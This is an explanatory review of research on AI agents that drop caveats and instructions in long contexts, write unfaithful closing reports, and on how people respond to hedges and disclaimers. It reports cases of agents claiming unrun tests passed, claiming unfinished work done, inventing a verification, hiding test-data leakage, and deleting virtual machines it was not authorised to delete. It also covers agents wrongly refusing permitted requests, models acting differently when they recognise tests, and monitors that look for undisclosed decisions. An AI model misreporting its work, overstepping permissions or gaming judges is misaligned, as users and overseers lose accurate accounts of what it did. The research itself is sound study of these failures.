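An agent can fail to act on a caveat even when the full text is still in its context window. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, gpt-oss-120b followed an instruction from the start of its history only 65% of the time, although nothing had been summarised. Three things could cause this, and they usually increase together. As an agent works on the market report, the note "figure unconfirmed" gets further from the sentence the agent is writing, the context gets longer, and the agent has more requirements to satisfy at once.

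Early research on long contexts mostly tested whether models could find and use information. *Lost in the Middle* (2024) found that models used information in the middle of a prompt less well than information near the beginning or end. A 2025 report from Chroma Research called the decline in performance as the input grows "context rot". More recent studies test whether models still obey a rule somewhere in the context.

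### Distance and length

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of filler to harmful and harmless agent tasks. Filler placed before the task only lengthens the context, while filler placed after it also puts distance between the task and the agent's work. In both models tested with both placements, GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined faster when the filler came after the task, so distance seems to reduce performance beyond the effect of length alone.

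The declines were large for models that accept a million tokens or more. With 200,000 tokens of random filler after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from about 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's score fell to zero, with a severe drop between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points. The tasks were the easiest versions and included step-by-step instructions, so planning difficulty is unlikely to explain the results.

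Adding filler to the context changed refusal rates for harmful requests in both directions. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of these requests without filler and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80%, to about 10% according to the paper's abstract but to half the original rate according to its results section. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout.

An agent can refuse more often without having become more careful. GPT-4.1-nano was also failing at harmless tasks, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. A few agents refused only after they had started, when they might already have called a tool.

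Newer models seem to handle long conversations better, at least when they have a single rule to follow. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, gave seven models one rule to follow throughout a conversation, without repeating it. On average, the models both completed the current task and obeyed the rule 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, at 62.4% overall. In another 216 tests, the other six models obeyed the rule 94.4% of the time at turn 12, 95.8% at turn 30 and 90.3% at turn 50.

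The study is small, and its breakdown by type of rule doesn't match its totals (GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.4% overall but no more than 96% on any type). The totals do match the counts of failures, and they show little sign of a general decline over 12 turns.

Newer models also vary in how well they maintain a refusal. In *BLINDSPOT* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Opus 4.6 gave in to continued pressure after at most 10% of their initial refusals, compared with 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. The much older Llama-3.3-70B also stayed at or below 10%, so a model's age is a poor predictor of whether it will maintain a refusal.

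### Prohibitions and positive instructions

In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage tested 12 models from eight providers on a fictional server fault. At turn 2, each model read a policy listing three things every reply had to include and five it had to avoid. Between turn 5 and turn 25, it had to write a report on the incident. Gamage recorded rule-by-rule results for four models. Gemma 4 31B obeyed all the rules in the basic version of the test. The table shows how often the other three complied at turn 5 and at turn 25. Each figure is based on 30 trials.

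| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
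| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while positive instructions persist. The clearest example is Mistral Large 3, which always included the incident number but complied with the ban on bullet points only 33% of the time by turn 16. The table supports a narrower conclusion, because models kept following most of the prohibitions and Qwen 3.5 often omitted the audit tag, which is a positive instruction. Models probably break a rule more often when it conflicts with how they would normally do the task. They tend to use bullet points and code blocks in technical reports, but can easily avoid the word "however".

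Imitation of earlier replies may also contribute. A model that includes the incident number in every reply has many recent examples to copy. Avoiding bullet points leaves no visible example, and if the model slips once and uses them, it has a bad example to copy.

Between turn 5 and turn 25, the share of trials with at least one broken rule rose for seven of the 12 models, fell for three and stayed the same for two.

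Gamage also tried to separate length from content. Across the trials, the number of tokens predicted failures but the number of turns did not. In another version of the test, Gamage added descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens, and most models broke rules more often. For Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, Gamage also tested slightly longer descriptions of neutral monitoring tools. The neutral text reproduced 38% of the increase for Gemini and none of it for Llama, so the content of the added text mattered more than its length for these two models. The longest contexts were about 35,000 tokens, so this doesn't rule out a stronger effect of length at the sizes Hadeliya and colleagues tested.

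### More requirements at once

Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, had coding agents build the same web service under a growing number of requirements. In the simplest version, the agents only had to use a particular web framework. Other versions also required up to three of the following: a layered code structure, a specific database and a specific library for accessing it. The researchers ran 291 checks on each service. Eight combinations of model and harness passed more than half the checks in the simplest version. With all the requirements, their pass rates fell by an average of 30 percentage points, with individual losses from 14 to 46.

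It would be easy to read this as agents ignoring more instructions as the instructions pile up, and Chen cites the study that way. In fact, the agents mostly obeyed the added requirements but wrote code that didn't work. The researchers scored any run that broke a requirement as zero, but without this penalty the average loss was still 28 points. Violations accounted for only 1% of the failed runs they analysed for Qwen3-Coder-Next. A more typical failure was a database query that ran and returned the wrong results. (The automated checks only looked for signs of compliance in the code, so they may have missed some violations.)

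Which requirements were added also mattered more than how many. Requiring the PostgreSQL database reduced the pass rate by 19 points on average, the layered structure by 9, and the database library by less than 2. GPT-5.2 did better with all three added requirements (48%) than with two (27%). The average input per run rose from 1.0 to 3.1 million tokens, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more requirements from the effect of a longer context.

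*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of competing demands. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight hard constraints. In one version, the user only typed "Continue" between drafts. In another with the same number of turns, the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or an extra component. These demands lowered adherence to the constraints by about 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Human raters found an outright violation in 7.7% of the proposals written in a single turn and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

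The models could still restate the constraints almost perfectly. The share of proposals that departed from a constraint the model had just restated ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B with Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, and from 42% to 99% with GPT-5.4 as judge. Because the two judges' results differ so much, the exact rates are unreliable, and most of the proposals that Claude counted stretched a constraint rather than broke it. But the measured drop in adherence under pressure was similar with both judges.

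Zhu and Yuan found the same gap between remembering a rule and obeying it. In 70 of the 79 failures they recorded, the model could state the rule when asked. At turn 50, the models recalled every numerical rule but obeyed them only 79% of the time. All five failures came from mistakes in carrying out rules that involved counting something in the reply.

When Chen placed the relevant policy among 15 unrelated rules, agents never broke it in 60 runs. This suggests that a demand that conflicts with a warning is a bigger problem than a long list of unrelated requirements. However, the harness had reinserted all of these rules after compaction, so none was far from the request.

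### How far this applies to caveats

None of these studies tested caveats. The results on refusals are the least relevant, because a model can learn in training to refuse harmful requests but can't learn there that a particular heat-pump figure is doubtful.

The results on instructions are more useful, but distance may affect caveats differently. A policy from turn 2 is far from everything the agent does later, while the note "figure unconfirmed" is right beside the figure. The risk begins when the agent copies "€14 billion" into a draft without the note. The nearest copy of the figure then has no caveat, and the agent may keep repeating that version. If the agent writes "€14 billion (unconfirmed)" each time, its tendency to imitate earlier text should help preserve the caveat, as it may have done for the incident number.

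Kruthof's results suggest that an agent may drop a caveat when a user asks for a clearer message or a more decisive conclusion, because removing the doubt is the easiest way to comply. The agent may still report the caveat correctly when asked, so asking it is a poor test of whether the report reflects the caveat. This is an inference from results on research proposals, but those results seem a better guide to caveats than the refusal results because the agent there also had to keep a qualification while improving a text.

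### Reminders near the decision

One remedy is to repeat the warning close to the point where it matters. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions at least every 10 turns for Mistral Large 3 and every 7 for Qwen 3.5, but does not report testing this. Seven turns could be too long for Qwen 3.5, which broke the ban on bullet points in 90% of trials at turn 5 when it had the extra tools.

Zhu and Yuan found that inserting the current rule before the model replied recovered 62% of the lost compliance and used 13% more tokens. With an added step that checked the reply against the rule, compliance rose by up to 24.4 points. A reminder can help even when the model can already recall the rule, but it doesn't fix every failure. A program that counts would probably enforce limits on length or number more reliably than another reminder.

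Reminders can make agents more precise as well as more cautious. Chen gave agents permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones, such as emailing a colleague when the rule banned only emails to outside recipients. With the rule in its original place in the full history, the agents completed 90% of these requests and wrongly refused the rest. When the harness compacted the history and reinserted the rule, they completed 99%.

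Asking the model to produce its own reminder is less reliable. Kruthof had models reflect on the brief after the second and fourth turns. For some models but not others, this reduced violations of constraints the model could restate. The proposals still became more complicated than the brief required.

An outdated reminder can mislead a model. When a user had changed a rule but Zhu and Yuan's system kept inserting the old one, the models followed the old rule in 74.3% of cases. Updating the stored rule reduced this to zero. A harness could mislead the agent in the same way if it kept showing the note on heat-pump sales after another source had confirmed the figure.

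## What agents' closing reports tell users about doubts

Many users read little besides an agent's closing report, so they may miss a caveat that the report omits, even if it lasted until the end of the task. Agents often omit these caveats. When researchers fed agents false tool returns and the agents adopted them, only 4.2% of the final answers contained a warning.

A report can fail to pass on a doubt in three ways. This invented example, from the end of the heat-pump task, contains all of them:

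> The market report is ready. European heat-pump sales came to €14 billion last year, and Poland was the sixth-largest market. I used 46 sources. Amounts are in euros at average annual exchange rates, growth rates exclude inflation, the Polish figure covers January to September only, and the charts use your house colours. Some figures may be inaccurate or out of date.

The agent leaves out the caveat on the €14 billion and presents the figure as settled, although the source marked it as unconfirmed. It buries the caveat on Poland between notes on exchange rates and chart colours, although three more months of sales could change Poland's rank. The last sentence is a blanket caveat that is true of almost any market report and doesn't help the user decide which figure to check.

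In a more useful report, the agent would say that the €14 billion figure comes from a page that marks it as unconfirmed, that a trade association gives €9 billion, and that Poland's rank may change. Researchers have mostly studied missing caveats, which they can find by comparing a report with the record of the work. Deciding whether a caveat is buried or too vague takes more judgement, and the studies below give no rate for either.

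### How much of the work a report mentions

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers agreed to share. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounted for 83% of the sessions. The researchers compared the agent's stated plan, the log of its 355,942 tool calls, and its closing report.

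A small Claude model extracted the individual steps from the plans and the individual claims from the reports. Fixed rules and the same model then matched claims to logged actions, which gave a measure of omission:

omission = 1 − (actions that a claim refers to ÷ all actions)

Average omission was 0.906, so a report referred to about one action in eleven. Much of that omission is due to the reports being short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Since the method matched each claim to at most one action, four claims could cover no more than 7% of 59 actions. A single claim, such as "I fixed the login form", may still be a good summary of thirty file reads and edits.

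The comparison with plans says more about doubts. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, agents never carried out 27.7% of the planned steps on average. To see whether reports concealed such changes, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich calculated a "repair" score:

repair = share of the report's steps found in order in the plan − share found in order in the log

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests. If its report mentions an edit and a test run, both steps are in the plan but only the edit is in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means the report is closer to the plan than to what the agent did.

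The median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But agents that departed further from their plans tended to write reports that favoured the plan more (rank correlation 0.55), and differences in the length of plans, logs and reports explained little of this.

That pattern is consistent with concealed changes, but it doesn't prove them. The study classified claims by the words in them, so an honest "I did not run the tests" might count as a test step and raise the score. But only 1,075 of the 20,641 claims (5%) concerned something the agent had not done. Even if each came from a different report, at most one report in five would contain such a claim, and some were reassurances, such as not having touched a configuration file. Agents therefore seem to rarely mention skipped steps, although some of those steps may no longer have mattered.

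The study gives no rate for omitted failures or doubts. It tried to measure how many claims the log failed to support, but the automated check agreed poorly with hand coding of 99 claims. The check accepted 67% of them as supported, whereas the human coder accepted 36%. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rightly draw no conclusion from it. Their hand-checked examples are still useful. In one, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running them.

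### Claims that go further than the evidence

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives a firmer figure, based on human annotation of reports from the same SWE-chat collection. One researcher compared each report with the preceding record of the work, and another verified the labels. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the record contradicted or did not support, and 57 contained three or more such claims. Annotators labeled a claim unsupported only if it went beyond what the agent had established, so a missing test was not enough on its own.

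Many of these claims left out a caveat. In one session, the agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real software and told the user that the plugin should start normally, but it hung as soon as the user tried it. The researchers suggest that the agent could have said that the isolated test had succeeded but that startup in the real program still needed to be checked.

In another session, an agent dropped a hedge it had received. The task was to find out why an audio player was silent, and a delegated assessment suggested that one component might not be receiving any sound. In its final report, the agent stated as fact that the component produced a stream without audio, and blamed it for the silence. Later diagnostics did not settle whether that was the cause. The same kind of drift from possibility to fact appeared when agents repeatedly retold or paraphrased a text, but in this session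 it occurred in real work and reached the user.

Yang, He and colleagues examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The agent had overstated its success in 69% of them. The sample probably over-represents errors that are easy to notice, such as software that still fails. Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of recorded agent time, though the medians were three messages and under six minutes.

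*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build and modify other agents, suggests that the problem extends beyond SWE-chat. In 13 of the 33 editing runs that produced a working delivery, the modified agent made at least one claim that its own records contradicted. Some builders also vouched for code that had never run in its final form. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent complete and validated, with all citations resolving, one round after a judge had told it there were no matching citations.

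#### Checking a report before the user reads it

Most of the evidence needed to catch these claims is already in the agent's history. Yang, He and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 409 reports with the records behind them and asked it to find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those that human annotators had marked, and 79% of its flags were correct. When it followed a procedure based on the researchers' categories of error, it found 87%, and 91% of its flags were correct.

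A harness could run this check before delivering the report and ask the agent to correct it, but nobody has yet shown that this would improve what users do. The detector can also be too strict. In one case it flagged a claim that installing a package had created a particular file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards, even though the installation normally creates it.

Rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims could produce more blanket caveats. Yang, He and colleagues give the example of an agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places when one was unfinished. Withdrawing the whole claim would remove the error but also hide the progress. A good correction still reports the six finished places and names the unfinished one. The researchers propose scoring three reports of the same work, one overstated, one accurate and one over-hedged, and giving full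 marks only to the accurate one.

### Decisions the user never hears about

An agent's report can contain no false statements and still omit a choice the user would have wanted to make. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentMonBench, which tests whether a second model, called a monitor, can find such choices. Because the benchmark scores the monitor and not the agent's report, it measures how hard undisclosed decisions are to find, rather than how often agents fail to disclose them.

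It has three parts, each with 100 examples:

- **SpecGAP** removes requirements from a software project's instructions and leaves the code alone. The monitor has to find important behaviour that the instructions no longer specify, such as how an evaluation scores unanswered questions.
- **SilentSwap** keeps the instructions but makes five changes to the code that contradict them without failing the existing tests. For example, an evaluation that should require an exact match might accept answers with a similar meaning.
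- **FeedbackTrace** uses real SWE-chat sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to name the decision that the user should have confirmed and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it.

Fixed rules scored whether a monitor had found the right code or evidence. Two judge models, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max, scored whether it had understood the decision. Eight monitors were tested with the raw material, then with a graph that groups related evidence and links it to the requirements. On FeedbackTrace, the monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions with the raw history, and in 37% to 61% with the graph.

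A separate analysis of failures lets us count successes for three of the monitors. The table gives the numbers found using the graph, with GLM-5.2 as judge where the scoring needed one.

| What the monitor had to find | Total | GPT-5.6 Luna | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour left open by the instructions | 484 | 122 | 226 | 211 |
| Location of changes that contradict the instructions | 500 | 279 | 361 | 389 |
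| Decisions that users later objected to | 100 | 41 | 43 | 45 |

With Qwen3.7-Max as judge, the monitors found only 34 or 35 of the 100 decisions in the last row. The monitors ran with extended reasoning off or set low, so they might do better with higher reasoning settings. On real sessions, the monitor's input included the relevant messages and tool returns every time it missed a decision, so lack of access to the evidence does not explain those failures.

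The main test also made the task easier because every session contained a decision worth raising, and the monitor's prompt included this fact. In a smaller test, Sun, Yan and colleagues mixed 50 such sessions with 50 that needed no disclosure. With the raw history, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the sessions that needed disclosure and 88% of those that didn't. Its warnings are close to a blanket caveat, since they appear almost as often when there is nothing to disclose. GLM-5.3 with the graph was more selective, flagging 54% and 16%, but it still missed nearly half of the sessions that needed disclosure.

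#### Five research tasks in Codex

The researchers also built the graph into a review procedure for OpenAI's Codex and ran Codex on five research tasks with and without it. In one task, Codex had to check a connection to an outside service, and the check passed because the program reused a stored response. Codex reported that the check had passed when it worked without the review, but with the review it said that the live connection remained unverified.

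In another task, 8 of the 80 extra training examples came from the test data. Codex initially delivered the model with the inflated score and didn't mention the overlap. With the review, it disclosed the problem and kept the original model.

Sun, Yan and colleagues say that without the review, Codex did not disclose the key issues in any of the five tasks, but their own record of one task is less clear. The plan for that task asked for the best-performing setting without saying whether accuracy or recall (the share of relevant cases that a classifier finds) mattered more. Codex chose accuracy and explained that assumption in its closing report, so the user got the caveat only after Codex had made the choice. With the review, Codex asked before choosing.

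Each task had only one run in each condition. The review also told Codex when to stop and what to look for, so part of the improvement may come from the checklist rather than the graph. The cases do show that an agent can often write the missing caveat if something prompts it to go back to the evidence.

### What developers ask for and what they measure

OpenAI and Anthropic already publish rules that call for specific caveats. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI advises them to express uncertainty when it would or should influence what the user does. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic holds Claude to the standards of a conscientious professional, including honesty about what it did and did not do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made.

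Under either document, the note on the €14 billion belongs in the closing report, because a user who saw it might check the figure or leave it out. A blanket caveat does not meet the Model Spec's standard, because it gives the user nothing specific to act on. The 37% of reports with an unsupported claim fall short of both documents. However, some of those sessions may be older than the constitution, and the study was not designed to test compliance with either document.

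OpenAI has disclosed similar failures. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledged in 2025 that Codex sometimes falsely claimed to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, including one that involved changing code that did not exist. Nolan also relays a second-hand story from the computer scientist Stuart Russell about a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to review. Claude reported that it had finished all 80 but had opened only 11.

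For newer models, developers report such failures in system cards, which describe their tests of a model. For one card, Anthropic used Claude to screen 886 everyday coding sessions with a near-final version of Mythos 5 for behaviour that would be surprising in a competent employee. The most frequent problem, with 41 instances, was stating an unverified guess as fact, without a caveat. The count is Anthropic's own, and the true number could be higher because the Claude model that screened the sessions may overlook the same gaps as the model that did the work.

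Other disclosures are individual cases. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists failures from that model's system card. In one, Claude said it was watching over proposed code changes when it wasn't, and in another it made up a verification. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes a user who authorised the deletion of three virtual machines. The model could not find them and deleted work on three others without asking. It later admitted that unsaved work on one of those machines might be lost. This was specific and honest, but the user needed to know about the substitution before the model deleted anything.

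Training may partly explain overconfident reports. Yang, He and colleagues point to evidence that confident closing language can sway models used as judges. In one project, a model trained to simulate an agent's surroundings learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores from a judge without making it more accurate. An agent trained on such scores could learn to leave out its doubts, though this has not yet been tested on closing reports.

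Good results in a developer's tests may not carry over to ordinary use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should consider its findings on whether models recognise tests. A model that recognises a test of honest reporting may report unfinished work there but play it down elsewhere.

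## How people respond to hedged answers and standing disclaimers

When a caveat reaches the closing report, the user still has to act on it. Most evidence on how people respond to caveats comes from experiments in which they read one answer to one question. Some experiments tested hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", which apply to a particular answer. Others tested standing disclaimers, such as "AI can make mistakes", which appear beside every answer whether it is right or wrong.

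### Hedged answers to medical questions

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, had 404 people in the United States answer eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in 2023 and chose the questions so that half the answers were wrong. Participants could follow the links in an answer or search the web themselves.

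One group saw only plain answers. For two other groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). The percentages in the table are estimates that allow for differences between people and questions.

| Group | People | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 104 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
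| First-person hedges on half the answers | 92 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 94 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 114 | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges reduced people's agreement with the AI by about 6 percentage points and raised their accuracy by about 9, recovering most of the accuracy they lost by having the AI. People without the AI drew on their own web search for 93% of answers, compared with 19% for people who saw AI answers without hedges. In an exploratory analysis, the accuracy gain appeared to come from people accepting fewer of the AI's wrong answers, although they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

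The evidence that "I'm not sure" works better than "it's not clear" is weak. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, the impersonal hedge reduced agreement more than the first-person one did. People in the impersonal group agreed with 84.7% of unhedged answers and 70.9% of hedged ones, a drop of 13.8 percentage points. In the first-person group, the drop was 6.1 points and not significant.

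The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. The hedges therefore probably helped by prompting people to check answers rather than by marking errors. In the first-person group, people reported using their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. Their accuracy was nearly the same on hedged and unhedged answers (75.7% and 73.6%), which suggests the hedges made them more careful in general.

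People who saw first-person hedges were less willing to use the system again, with an average rating of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for plain answers. One participant found the system too non-committal to trust.

### How often people rely on each phrase

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how people interpret individual phrases. They showed 25 people trivia questions about little-known capital cities, each with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants had to decide whether to rely on the answer or look it up later.

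| Opening words | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly certain it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "It's definitely" | 96% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

Each of the 25 participants accounts for four percentage points, so the gap between "I think" and "I'm pretty sure" is only two people. But the difference between the two ends of the table is much too large to be due to chance.

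People relied on plain statements, such as "The answer is", 86% of the time, almost as often as on expressions of certainty (89%). Leaving out a caveat therefore has much the same effect as claiming certainty. Only 5% of answers from nine 2023 models contained any expression of confidence or doubt when the researchers didn't ask for a confidence level. An open-source reward model, which scores answers for use in training other models, gave plain statements an average score of 4.0 and hedged ones −1.9.

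Differences between the tasks help explain why the rate for "I'm not sure, maybe it's" was only 4% in the trivia game, while people in the medical experiment agreed with more than 70% of hedged answers. In the trivia game, people had only the phrase to go on and could look up the answer without penalty. In the medical experiment, they saw a full answer with links and had to commit to yes or no, and many would have chosen the same answer without the AI. The trivia rates show what people take a phrase to mean, but the medical results are a better guide to how much a hedge changes what they do.

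#### Learning what a hedge is worth

People can learn how far to trust an AI's wording if they find out which answers were right. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues had three more groups of 25 people play 50 rounds each, this time with the full answer visible and feedback after every round. In one group, confident answers were always right and hedged ones always wrong. Players in this group relied on 94% of confident answers and 7% of hedged ones in the early rounds. After about 20 rounds, they relied on 99% of confident answers and 1% of hedged ones.

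Another group's AI gave five confident but wrong answers in the first 20 rounds. Its wording was reliable again in the last 30 rounds, but these players still made the right choice only 86% of the time, compared with 98% for a group whose AI had instead hedged five right answers. The groups were small, but the result suggests that a few early confident errors harm later decisions more than a few unnecessary hedges do.

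### Hedges in other languages

The trivia participants were all in the United States and read English. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) repeated the game with people fluent in English and one other language. The researchers recruited 45 people for each of French, German and Japanese, who each answered 30 questions in English and 30 in the other language. The phrases came mostly from answers by GPT-4o and two Llama models, all since superseded. The researchers also studied the models' wording in Mandarin, but left Mandarin out of the game because the models produced too few weak expressions.

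Before the game, fluent speakers rated how much certainty each phrase expressed. They classed the literal equivalent of "I think it's X" as moderate in French and German but weak in Japanese. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of confidence were weak, compared with about 4% in English.

More hedging might be expected to protect Japanese readers, but the participants relied more on Japanese phrases of every strength than on English phrases in the same class. For the strongest phrases, the rates were 78.9% in Japanese and 66.3% in English. Rathi and colleagues combine reliance with the model's errors in one measure:

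overreliance risk = P(person relies | confident wording) × P(answer is wrong | confident wording)

For GPT-4o, multiplying readers' rate of reliance on confident answers by the model's error rate gives 66.3% × 11.3% = 7.5% in English and 78.9% × 14.9% = 11.7% in Japanese. A confident answer was therefore about 1.6 times as likely to mislead a reader in Japanese as in English. Higher reliance accounts for less than half of that difference, since reliance was 1.19 times as high in Japanese while the error rate was 1.32 times as high.

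The finding about Japanese comes from one group of 45 people, and it concerns confident phrases as well as hedges. It is still a reason not to translate hedges word for word. If an agent finds heat-pump sales figures on a Japanese website and writes its report in English, a literal translation could make the source seem more or less certain than it was. A concrete caveat such as "a trade association gives €9 billion" is probably easier to translate accurately, because it depends less on how people interpret a phrase like "I think".

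### Standing disclaimers

ChatGPT's standing disclaimer is "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kiyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested it on 186 medical students in a randomised trial. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases, choosing between two conditions. They then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other condition was correct, and could change their diagnosis. Half of the students saw the warning displayed prominently with the explanation.

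Students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% with it. The paper's title calls this a failure, but the estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so the data are compatible with the warning cutting the rate to about 8%, raising it to about 32%, or anything in between.

Students already rejected the advice about 85% of the time, and Kiyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was so low that a further warning could hardly reduce it. A warning might have more effect on people who initially trust the system. Each case fitted both diagnoses, so the trial measured how often students took advice, not how often they accepted wrong advice.

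*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) includes this trial in a table of 18 studies. It reviews research on AI systems that organisations provide to customers, patients or employees, though much of its evidence comes from related settings. General warnings that the AI may be wrong had the weakest and most mixed effects of the methods it covers.

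Two other experiments in the review had similar results. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people advice from a language model on logic and estimation problems, in some conditions with a disclaimer that stayed on screen. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the disclaimer and two other interventions each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Spearing and colleagues (2025) found that a warning about AI as a source lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims from an AI.

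More specific warnings look more promising. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) told people where a particular AI tended to fail, which helped them notice errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task. Blanchard and colleagues caution that the evidence for such warnings is still limited.

#### Why a constant warning carries little information

A short calculation shows why a standing disclaimer can't help a user decide which answer to check. By Bayes' rule, a warning changes the odds that an answer is wrong as follows:

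odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning | answer wrong) ÷ P(warning | answer right)

A standing disclaimer appears with every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help readers tell which answers are wrong. Selective hedging can. If one figure in ten is wrong, and an agent hedges 60% of its wrong figures and 10% of its right ones, then a hedged figure has a 40% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% for figures overall.

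A disclaimer can still be useful to someone who doesn't know that AI systems make errors, because it can change their general expectations. After that, they learn nothing new from seeing it again. The random hedges in the medical experiment were no more informative, but participants couldn't know this and probably took them as signs that particular answers might be wrong.

### Habituation and extra trust

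There are two common claims about why disclaimers fail. One is habituation: people respond less to a warning the more often they see it. The other is that a disclaimer can make a system look honest and so increase trust in it. Todkar (2026) makes both claims about AI in *The Transparency Trap*, based on an exploratory survey.

The 52 respondents, most of them highly educated, gave 378 usable ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine or AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, while others had one in small or bold text at the end or in a banner at the top. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted each paragraph and how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

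The position of the disclaimer made no significant difference to its reported influence. The average rating was 3.40 for bold text at the end, 3.26 for the banner and 3.23 for small text. With no disclaimer at all, the average was still 3.12, even though 1 meant "no influence", so the question can't have measured influence very well.

Todkar sees evidence of habituation in the AI paragraphs, which scored 3.11 with the banner and 3.12 with no disclaimer. That gap is too small to mean anything, and respondents saw only about ten paragraphs in one sitting. To show habituation, a study would have to follow the same people over many exposures and check whether their response weakened. Habituation to AI disclaimers is plausible, because people tune out other repeated warnings, but this survey doesn't demonstrate it. People may also ignore a disclaimer because they have understood that it is always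 there. Either way, a user who has stopped reading a line in the interface could miss a specific warning that later appears in the same place.

The evidence that disclaimers raise trust is weaker still. It comes from some respondents' answers to open-ended questions. One wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. The survey compared average trust ratings across subjects and persuasive wording, but not between paragraphs with and without a disclaimer. Respondents trusted the AI paragraphs slightly less than the others. In a much larger experiment, Kim and colleagues found that neither kind of hedge significantly increased trust, but they did not test a standing disclaimer.

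The claim still deserves a proper test, because extra trust would do harm when the AI is wrong. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) studied people who used a chatbot to search for information. Those who trusted it more were less likely to end up with the right answer when its first answer was wrong, and more likely to when it was right. These are correlations, so they don't show that raising someone's trust would have the same effects.

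### What carries over to agentic work

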